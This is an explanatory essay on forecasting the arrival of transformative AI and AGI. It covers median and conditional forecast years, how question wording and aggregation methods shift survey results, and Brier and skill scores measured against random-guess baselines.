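# Forecasting the arrival of transformative AI: median years, calibration and random guessing

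## What a forecast of AI arrival states

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People in the field call estimates of its arrival "timelines". Governments and investors now plan around them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls the timing question an "active strategic and policy concern".

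Most published estimates are for an event related to transformative AI rather than transformative AI itself. The event is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, though definitions differ. Surveys of researchers use two stricter targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than workers do. For all these events, the figure reported publicly is usually the median year, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

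### From a spread of dates to a median

A median year is one point taken from a probability distribution, which shares out 100% of probability among all the dates on which the event could happen, with some left over for "never". Suppose that an invented forecaster, Ana, shares hers out like this for AGI:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
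|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 20% | 20% |
| 2030–2034 | 25% | 45% |
| 2035–2039 | 15% | 60% |
| 2040–2059 | 20% | 80% |
| 2060–2099 | 10% | 90% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 10% | – |

The middle column shows the distribution, and the right-hand column shows its running total. Plotting that total against the years gives the cumulative curve, which never falls. Ana's median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. The curve is at 45% at the end of 2034. If she spreads the next 15 percentage points evenly, at three a year, it reaches 48% in 2035 and 51% in 2036, so her median year is 2036.

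Other dates in the same table could also be reported as Ana's forecast. Her most likely single year, or mode, falls in 2027–2029, because 20 points over three years is nearly seven a year and no later period averages as many. Her conditional median, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, is 2034, because she puts 90 points before 2100 and the running total reaches half of them, 45, at the end of that year. The middle half of her probability runs from 2030 to 2054. A journalist could truthfully report her forecast as 2028, 2034 or 2036 without any change in her views.

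The year given in a published forecast is not always an unconditional median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Seven months later, they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the expert median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

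The spread around a median can be more informative than the median itself. Barnett (2020) posted the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one. About 1,800 people had answered by the end of October 2025. Their combined median was June 2033, and the middle half of the probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045, according to the page for a companion question by Anthony (2020). The range extends less than five years before the median and twelve years after it. This lopsided shape is common in forecasts of this kind because the possible dates start at the present and have no upper limit.

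Surveys add one more step, because many people's answers have to be combined into a single forecast. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as "10% by 2030". Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's three points and combine the fitted distributions into one, and that both steps require judgement. For HLMI, AI Impacts did this with 1,714 answers, and the averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047. That year need not be any respondent's own median. Other studies report the median of the respondents' individual median years, which can differ from the year given by the averaged curve.

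### Three ways to judge a probability

If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, nobody can tell from that one day whether the forecast was wrong. Judging probabilities takes many forecasts. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives 60% on five of the days, including the three wet ones, and 0% on the other five.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Suppose it rains on 3 of 10 days. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, since 3 ÷ 10 = 30%. A second forecaster, who gives 60% on five days and 0% on the other five, is also perfectly calibrated if all the rain falls in the first group, since 3 ÷ 5 = 60% and 0 ÷ 5 = 0%. The first forecaster doesn't help someone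 decide which day to carry an umbrella, because the forecast is the same every day.

The first forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A simple measure of discrimination is the average probability of rain given on wet days minus the average given on dry days. For the first forecaster, this is 30% − 30% = 0. The second gave 60% on every wet day and an average of (2 × 60% + 5 × 0%) ÷ 7 ≈ 17% on the seven dry days, a difference of about 43 percentage points.

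The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster gets (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.21. The second gets (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) ÷ 10 = 0.12. A person who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 whatever happens.

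A forecast of a date can be scored this way once its cumulative curve is split into yes-or-no questions. Ana gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2029. If it has not arrived by then, her penalty is 0.2² = 0.04; if it has, her penalty is 0.8² = 0.64. The later rows of her table give more questions of the same form. But these questions all concern one event, so they are far from independent tests, unlike forecasts for ten days of weather, which are roughly independent.

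### Who makes the forecasts

The published dates come from surveyed researchers, superforecasters, open forecasting platforms, model builders and company leaders. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers most of these groups and finds a different weakness in each.

Surveyed researchers have published on AI and understand the technology. A survey that reaches thousands of them also depends less on who is most eager to talk. But a specialist in one type of algorithm has no particular practice in judging trends across the field or putting numbers on them.

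Tournament organisers, by contrast, picked superforecasters for their accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions, and few superforecasters know AI well. Knowing more about AI may change their forecasts a good deal. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030, using the same definition of AGI. Knowledge of AI may not explain the whole difference, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and because people who choose to study AI may already think it important.

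That second worry also applies to open platforms such as Metaculus. Their combined forecasts have done well on near-term political and economic events, but the people who forecast AGI there seem to be unusually interested in it.

Model builders make assumptions about factors such as computing power, the pace of research and how much AI speeds that research up, and then calculate a date. The best-known group at present is the AI Futures Project, several of whose members wrote *AI 2027*. Outsiders can see which assumption in a model most affects the date, but few check. Sarma and colleagues say the field still lacks independent validation of influential models.

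Leaders of AI companies see new systems before anyone else, but they also need to raise money. 80,000 Hours rates them among the most accurate on recent progress, though somewhat too optimistic. Their employees hold similar views. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, which published the survey, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. This gap could come from inside knowledge, but also from the fact that people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to go and work there.

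The groups also overlap. Eli Lifland, for example, is a leader of Samotsvety and a co-author of *AI 2027*, so when a forecasting group and a model agree, the same person has sometimes contributed to both.

Forecasts available in late 2026 give dates from 2027 to 2116, but they cover several different events and some are up to three years old. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, largely because of an outside estimate that AI already speeds up one company's progress. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted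 that some leaders of frontier laboratories placed AGI one to four years away, which means 2030 at the latest. The Metaculus median was 2033 in February. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May, the conditional median was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The 2023 survey of researchers, still the most recent large one when the RAND review appeared, gives 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

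### The sceptical argument

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines still could not do this by 1985. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. No such machine existed by 1978, and Minsky later disputed the quotation.

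With that history and an 89-year spread in view, a sceptic can argue that the whole exercise is empty. The argument has four premises.

1. The question has no fixed meaning. "AGI" stands for different events in different people's forecasts. Two people who name different years may not disagree at all, and on the day itself they could still dispute whether the thing had arrived.
2. An event that happens once cannot show who is skilled. If AGI arrives in 2033, somebody will have said 2033. With thousands of forecasts in circulation, that person may have had insight or luck, and no second arrival will come along to settle which.
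3. Experts here lack the conditions under which experts learn to forecast. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and does so hundreds of times a year. Nobody has ever had that kind of correction on a forecast of AGI.
4. No method has done better than simple guessing. Surveys, tournaments, platforms and models have all produced dates, and none has a record that beats the dates a person could pick without special knowledge.

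The sceptic concludes that nobody can give the year better than chance.

Some people who take AI forecasting seriously accept parts of the sceptic's argument. Sarma and colleagues write that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check calibration against, and that much of the apparent disagreement comes from differing definitions, though a substantial part remains even when forecasters share definitions and information. 80,000 Hours does not consider any of the forecasts especially reliable. Neither goes as far as the sceptic, whose argument, if it works, counts as much against a forecast of 2116 as against one of 2027. It is therefore not a claim that AGI is far away, as people sometimes think.

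## Why a single median year is unstable

The median year in a forecast of AGI depends on how AGI is defined, how the question is asked and how the answers are combined. Definitions vary widely, which supports the sceptic's first premise that people who name different years may not disagree, because "AGI" stands for different events in their forecasts. Even when the definition stays the same, researchers give later dates if a survey asks for the probability of AGI by given years than if it asks for the years by which AGI reaches given probabilities. Analysts also get different years when they combine the same answers in different ways. Differences that come from the survey question or the method of combining answers are not evidence for the premise.

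### Capability, deployment and social effect

HLMI and FAOL concern what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them. In AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. If a laboratory built machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people but never used them, HLMI and FAOL would both have arrived.

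The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same experts and superforecasters, and it also surveys members of the public. Its April and May 2026 round defined AGI partly by deployment, requiring the system to be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that did a lawyer's work at three times a lawyer's wage could therefore help to meet this definition, but it would fail the test for HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people.

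Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society. A LEAP question covers this effect using the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by social impact. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact will be at Level 9 in 2040 and an 11% chance that it will be at Level 10, a total of 35% for an impact at least as large as agriculture's. Their answers about AGI, worked through below, imply a chance of only about 20% that AGI arrives by 2039. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is a mean and the other comes from medians. But it is coherent to think the social effect more likely than AGI, because AI could transform an economy while remaining worse than good professionals at a few jobs. AGI could also be on sale for years before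 people reorganised their work around it.

| Event | What must be true | Physical work counts? | Cost limit | Latest forecast given here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than workers | 50% by 2047 (2023 survey) |
| FAOL | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better than workers | Yes | Cheaper than workers | 50% by 2116 (2023 survey) |
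| AGI as LEAP defines it | A system on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work | No | Up to five times the cost of workers | 50% by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 (2026 survey) |
| Transformative AI | Society changes about as much as in the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not specified | None | 35% by 2040 for Level 9 or above (2026 survey) |

The AI systems of December 2026 do not meet the definitions of HLMI or FAOL. "Every task" includes wiring a house and operating on a patient, and no machine does all such work unaided and for less money than people. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work but requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every desk job, and nobody has shown that it does. Society has also not yet changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution.

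The answer is less clear under the looser definition, AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Whether that amounts to most intellectual work depends on which tasks count and how reliable the results must be. As the sceptic's premise describes, someone who says AGI is already here and someone who says it is decades away could therefore agree about everything current models can do.

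Even a detailed definition can be inconsistent. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals, but a footnote describes the event as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Outperforming the best accountant in the world is harder than outperforming one who is better than 90% of accountants, so a panellist with the footnote's version in mind would have good reason to name a later year.

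### Every task or every occupation

HLMI and FAOL ought to arrive at nearly the same time. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation. On that reading FAOL cannot come later than HLMI, and a consistent forecaster would give it at least as high a probability in every year. Surveyed researchers put it decades later in all three rounds for which Grace and colleagues give dates:

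| Survey round | Median for HLMI | Median for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Different people answered the two questions (in 2023, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL), so no respondent contradicted themselves in this way. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

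Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have read "occupations", but not "tasks", as including physical work, or may have considered adoption despite instructions not to.

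The instruction about disruption can hardly explain the whole gap. The published curves give HLMI a little over a 50% chance of arriving by 2051 and FAOL a 20% chance. If respondents saw these as the same event and thought a major disruption would prevent it, they would have to put the chance of such a disruption before 2051 at about 60%, since 50% × (1 − 60%) = 20%. That would be a very pessimistic forecast for a whole profession. The questions about occupations look like a better explanation, because someone who has just named the hardest job to automate may be more cautious about all jobs. Respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers) and jobs in the sciences (77), rather than manual work. A survey could test this explanation by asking the same questions about occupations before asking about HLMI.

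Changes over time are mixed evidence that the two questions track the same opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait until the HLMI median fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait until the FAOL median fell from 142 years to 93, a drop of about 35% in both cases. But between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI median moved one year earlier while the FAOL median moved 28 years later. Forecasts of nearer events were much steadier in calendar terms. For 32 narrower tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median moved only one year earlier on average. AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

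Readers rarely hear about the FAOL date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. People therefore remember 2047 from the survey, although the same researchers put the 50% date in the next century when asked about occupations.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

There are two ways to ask about a point on a cumulative curve. If asked for the year in which her curve crosses 50%, Ana, the invented forecaster from the previous section, would answer 2036. If asked how likely AGI is to have arrived by the end of 2036, she would answer 51%. Both answers come from the same curve, so it should not matter which question she gets.

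AI Impacts tested whether it matters. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the number of years. Grace and colleagues call this the fixed-probabilities wording. The other half received numbers of years and filled in the probabilities, which is the fixed-years wording. Each person kept the same wording throughout the survey. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023 before any processing:

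| What respondents had to fill in | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People asked how long until HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving typically said 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years typically said 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years. The 2016 survey had the same mismatch. Researchers put the 50% point at 40 years, but gave a 30% chance when asked about 40 years. After curve fitting and averaging, the 2023 median for HLMI was 17 years (2040) when the question fixed the probability and 34 years (2057) when it fixed the year. AI Impacts gave the two wordings equal weight to get its widely quoted median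 of 2047. Using only one wording would have moved that date seven years earlier or ten years later.

Both versions define HLMI identically, so its meaning doesn't explain the effect. It also appears for events that are much easier to picture, such as machines becoming able to replace retail salespeople. Adamczewski found that people given fixed years typically gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2043. Among people asked to name the year for a 50% chance, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

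The reason the wording matters so much is uncertain. One possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just been given. A list of 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest a sensible range, and so may a list of 10%, 50% and 90%. The format also affects how people can express doubt. When the years are fixed, someone who thinks FAOL may never happen can write 0% beside 50 years, as at least 15% of respondents did. With fixed probabilities, the same person has to name a year by which the chance is 90%. Grace and colleagues say in their preprint that they do not know which wording gives more accurate forecasts.

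Careless drafting is a poor explanation for the sensitivity to wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says her team had test respondents think aloud while they answered, then revised the questions. The team found the sensitivity in early rounds and has kept both versions since so that readers can see the effect. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

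The survey also provided an indirect estimate of the date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same average speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This gives only a weak reason to take the HLMI date more seriously than the FAOL date, because a researcher's own area is narrower than "every task" and the calculation ignores the acceleration that most respondents reported.

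### Who answers, and in which year

Surveys taken a few years apart differ in their respondents as well as their dates, so similar medians can hide a change of opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers who had not taken part before gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which was not significantly different from the 2016 result. The survey also included people who had answered in 2016, and their combined median had moved from 2062 to 2076, which put the event 57 years away instead of 46.

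Forecasts also vary with where respondents studied. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Their response rate was 84% of the overall rate, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier year. AI Impacts could measure this because it looked up the backgrounds of many people who did not reply. Grace argues that the overall response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of specialists that large, and that the invitation was too vague to attract people with one particular view. Her case is persuasive, so bias in who replied is probably a smaller problem than the wording of the questions.

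The median year in these surveys has moved both later and earlier, although Sarma and colleagues describe the surveys' history as "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates". The medians they list went from roughly mid-century in a survey by Müller and Bostrom to 2061 in the 2016 round, then back to 2047 in the 2023 round. The people whom researchers asked again in 2019 had also moved their estimates later. The one large shift towards earlier dates happened between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period in which ChatGPT came out.

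### Turning thousands of answers into one curve

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at the steps that lead from each respondent's three points to the published year.

The first step is to fit a curve to each person's points. AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, a standard family of lopsided curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, and the analyst needs a rule for choosing the best fit. AI Impacts minimised the sum of squared errors, Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)², where pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave and p̂ᵢ is the height of the fitted curve at the same date.

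Adamczewski objects that this rule treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere on the scale. Near 50% such an error hardly changes the forecast, but near 100% it can turn doubt into near-certainty. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which is odds of 9 to 1. The fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%, or odds of about 7,000 to 1. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried a different penalty, the log loss, −Σ[pᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)], which grows very large when the fitted probability p̂ᵢ is very close to 0 or 1 and the respondent's pᵢ is not. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither made much difference to the combined forecast, so this flaw does not explain why the median year is unstable.

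The second step is to combine the individual curves, and the choice of method matters more here. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. Suppose five people give the chance of FAOL by some early year as 1%, 2%, 5%, 70% and 95%. The mean is about 35% and the median is 5%. If they give 10%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100% for a much later year, the mean is about 73% and the median is 95%. The median curve therefore starts lower, finishes higher and rises more steeply, which makes the combined forecast look more certain.

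A large majority of respondents gave full automation of labor (FAOL) very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a minority gave it high ones. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. Neither a mean nor a median describes such a group well, since few of its members hold a view in the middle.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities fails because a few people wrote enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Statisticians often recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, this method gives about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But this method fails here too, because a single answer of exactly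 0% makes the result 0%, and many respondents said 0% or 100%.

Adamczewski's third change was to pool the answers about HLMI and FAOL, with equal weight for each, on the grounds that they are two wordings of one question. His results, with the earlier ones for comparison, are:

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
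| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table gives 2110 as the median for FAOL, while his text and the published paper give 2116.)

Most of the 26-year move from 2047 to 2073 must come from adding the FAOL answers. The pooled row differs from the HLMI row in its curves, averaging and questions, but Adamczewski notes that when he kept HLMI and FAOL apart, his methods and the original ones gave very similar median years. Using medians mainly affects the width of the forecast. The gap between the 20% and 80% points is 79 years for HLMI and 792 for FAOL in the original analysis, and 55 in his. He acknowledges that there is little reason to prefer using medians, and rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

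Researchers still disagree widely, despite the narrower gap. The thin band around the curve in the published charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it is bound to be narrow with thousands of respondents. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski prefers to shade the middle half of respondents. For 2048, where his combined curve gives a 20% chance, that half ranges from 1% to 60%.

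### When the forecast assumes that AGI arrives

LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panellists first estimated the probability of that, and the median answer was 80%. They then assumed it would happen and gave dates. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

To remove the assumption, multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

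| Date | Chance of arrival by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance of arrival by then, without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2050. The unconditional median is the year in which the right-hand column reaches 50%, which happens when the middle column reaches 50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%. That is halfway between the middle column's values for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so the unconditional median is about 2057.

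A conditional median can also stay the same even when experts change their minds substantially. Suppose the experts kept the same conditional dates but lowered their probability that AGI would arrive this century from 80% to 60%. They would still report 2050, but their unconditional median would move to about 2077. If they lowered the probability below 50%, the unconditional median would not fall in this century. If they raised it to 95%, the unconditional median would be about 2052.

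The figure of 2057 is approximate for two reasons. One is the straight line between 2050 and 2065. The panel's probability is already thinning out by then, since the 25 points before 2050 take 11 years and the next 25 take 15, so the true crossing is probably a little earlier. The more serious reason is that the 80% and the 50% are medians from separate questions, and the expert in the middle on one need not be in the middle on the other. Imagine a panel of three:

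| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

The reliable method is to multiply each expert's two estimates and then take the median of the results, which gives 24%. Multiplying the two medians instead gives 40%.

The condition also affects comparisons between surveys. The median years for HLMI (2047) and LEAP's AGI (2050) are close, but that is weak evidence that the two groups of experts agree. The 2047 figure covers physical work, is conditional on science continuing undisrupted and dates from 2023, while the 2050 figure excludes physical work, is conditional on arrival before 2100 and dates from 2026. LEAP's experts were also forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the day a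 system first meets the definition.

### What to report in place of one year

Adamczewski recommends never summarizing the survey by its 50% year alone. His short summary is that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and likely (80%) to be feasible by 2103. A longer version adds the spread of opinion at each date. Giving two dates with their probabilities is better than giving only "2047", because readers are less likely to mistake them for a prediction that something will happen in a given year.

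Adamczewski's pooling of HLMI and FAOL is harder to accept as the headline result. The pooled curve averages two sets of answers that contradict each other, and a reader who sees only 2048 and 2103 will not learn that the wording of the question moved the median by 69 years. He replies that most people will remember one result whatever the researchers do, and that presenting two lets everyone choose the one they like. He also points out that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to pooling in principle should object to the 2047 figure too. That is a fair point about consistency, but it is also a reason to publish the separate figures beside any pooled one, which he supports.

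A usable summary of the LEAP results could be that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and that the panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. Unlike "Experts expect AGI in 2050", this summary specifies the event and gives the survey date, the chance that the event does not happen this century and two points on the probability curve.

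The sceptic's premise is right about years given without a definition, but not about every forecast in the field. Someone who hears "AGI by 2033" and "AGI by 2050" cannot tell whether the two forecasters disagree until each has said what would count as AGI. The respondents who were asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI all saw the same definition and wording, and their answers still differed enormously. About 15% said seven years or less (2030 at the latest), and about 15% said 50 years or more (2073 at the earliest). Some of them may have read the definition differently, but they also disagree about the future of AI, because it is hard to believe that different readings account for a gap of 43 years.

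The wording effects point to a weakness that the premise does not mention, which is that many researchers seem to have no settled forecast for a survey to record, only a loose expectation that they turn into numbers when asked. Adamczewski observes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable", and the fixed-years experiment supports that description. A better definition would not solve this problem, because the effect is just as visible in forecasts about retail salespeople, whose job everyone understands. Better definitions would help with the dispute that the sceptic predicts when transformative AI arrives, and forecasters can write criteria in advance for settling it. LEAP already has such a rule, a majority vote of its own panel.

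## What counts as beating a random guess

The sceptic's fourth premise is that no method has done better than simple guessing. Testing it requires choosing a simple baseline forecast to represent guessing and a score to measure how far a forecaster improves on it. Either choice can change the result. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 beats someone who answers 50% to every question, but if only a tenth of the events happened, she loses to someone who answered 10% to every question.

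### Guessing at yes-or-no questions

A person who knows nothing about a set of yes-or-no questions can answer them in several ways, and these ways get very different Brier scores.

| Strategy | Expected penalty per question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 50% | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Answer with a random probability between 0% and 100% | ∫₀¹ (1 − x)² dx = 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Flip a coin and answer 0% or 100% | ½ × 0² + ½ × 1² | 0.5 |

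These scores are the same whether the events happen or not. All three strategies give 50% on average and differ only in how much their answers vary. The expected penalty is 0.25 plus the variance of the answers, which is 0, 1/12 and 1/4 respectively. A forecaster who scores 0.30 therefore beats the two strategies whose answers vary but loses to always answering 50%. The score for random guessing also depends on which answers are possible. If a survey attaches 10%, 50% or 90% to each event, assigning those numbers at random scores (0.9² + 0.5² + 0.1²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.36 on average.

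A stronger baseline is to always forecast p, the share of events that happen. Its Brier score is (1 − p)² on the events that happen and p² on the rest, so the average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when half the events happen, 0.21 when 30% do and 0.09 when 10% do. Questions about whether something dramatic will happen within a year tend to resolve "no", so a low Brier score on them can be easy to get. This baseline benefits somewhat from hindsight, since nobody knows p exactly until the questions close. It is fairer to use the share from earlier questions of the same kind.

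To put the comparison in one number, forecasters use a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

*Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012), a paper on predicting peak winds, describes skill as the relative gain over a reference forecast. Zero means no gain and 100% means a perfect forecast. The better of the two weather forecasters in the opening section had a Brier score of 0.12. Her skill is 43% against the base rate, 52% against a constant 50%, 64% against random probabilities and 76% against coin flips. Reporting her as "76% better than chance" or as 43% better would be accurate in either case, because the two figures use different reference forecasts.

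A score should also give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected result only by reporting their true beliefs. The Brier score is strictly proper because, if you believe the chance is q and state x, your expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (x − q)², which is smallest when x = q.

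*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) points out that a skill score can fail this test even when the underlying score passes it. Suppose an organiser calculates a skill score for each question against a baseline of 10%, then averages them. Each skill score divides the forecaster's penalty by the baseline's, which is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the same error lowers the skill score 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% would do best by stating about 0.5%. Averaging the raw scores before comparing them with the baseline's avoids most of this problem, provided there are many questions.

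### Guessing a year

Dates need a different treatment. Suppose that AGI is certain to arrive within the next 100 years and that every date is equally likely. Someone who names the date a years from now has an a/100 chance of being too late, by a/2 years on average, and a (100 − a)/100 chance of being too early, by (100 − a)/2 years on average. The expected miss is

(a² + (100 − a)²) ÷ 200 years.

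If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in a given century, guessing the start or end of the century misses by 50 years on average, guessing a random date misses by 33, and guessing the midpoint misses by 25. Guessing the midpoint takes no knowledge of AI, yet its average error is a quarter smaller than that of a random date, so beating a random date is very weak evidence of forecasting skill.

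The length of the window matters even more. If the window is 1,000 years, a random date misses by 333 years on average, so anyone who named a year in this century will do far better than that if AGI arrives in this century. A shorter window makes the same forecasts look worse by comparison, so people can choose a window that favors the conclusion they want.

The choice of score also determines which year a forecaster should name. Ana, for example, thinks there is a 45% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2034, and her running total passes 50% in 2036. If an organiser scores her by how many years she misses by, her best answer is 2036, her median. Naming 2035 instead of 2034 brings her a year closer if AGI arrives in 2035 or later, which she thinks is 55% likely, and takes her a year further away otherwise, so 2035 is the better answer. Naming 2036 is better still for the same reason, but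 2037 is worse than 2036 because she thinks AGI will more likely than not have arrived by the end of 2036.

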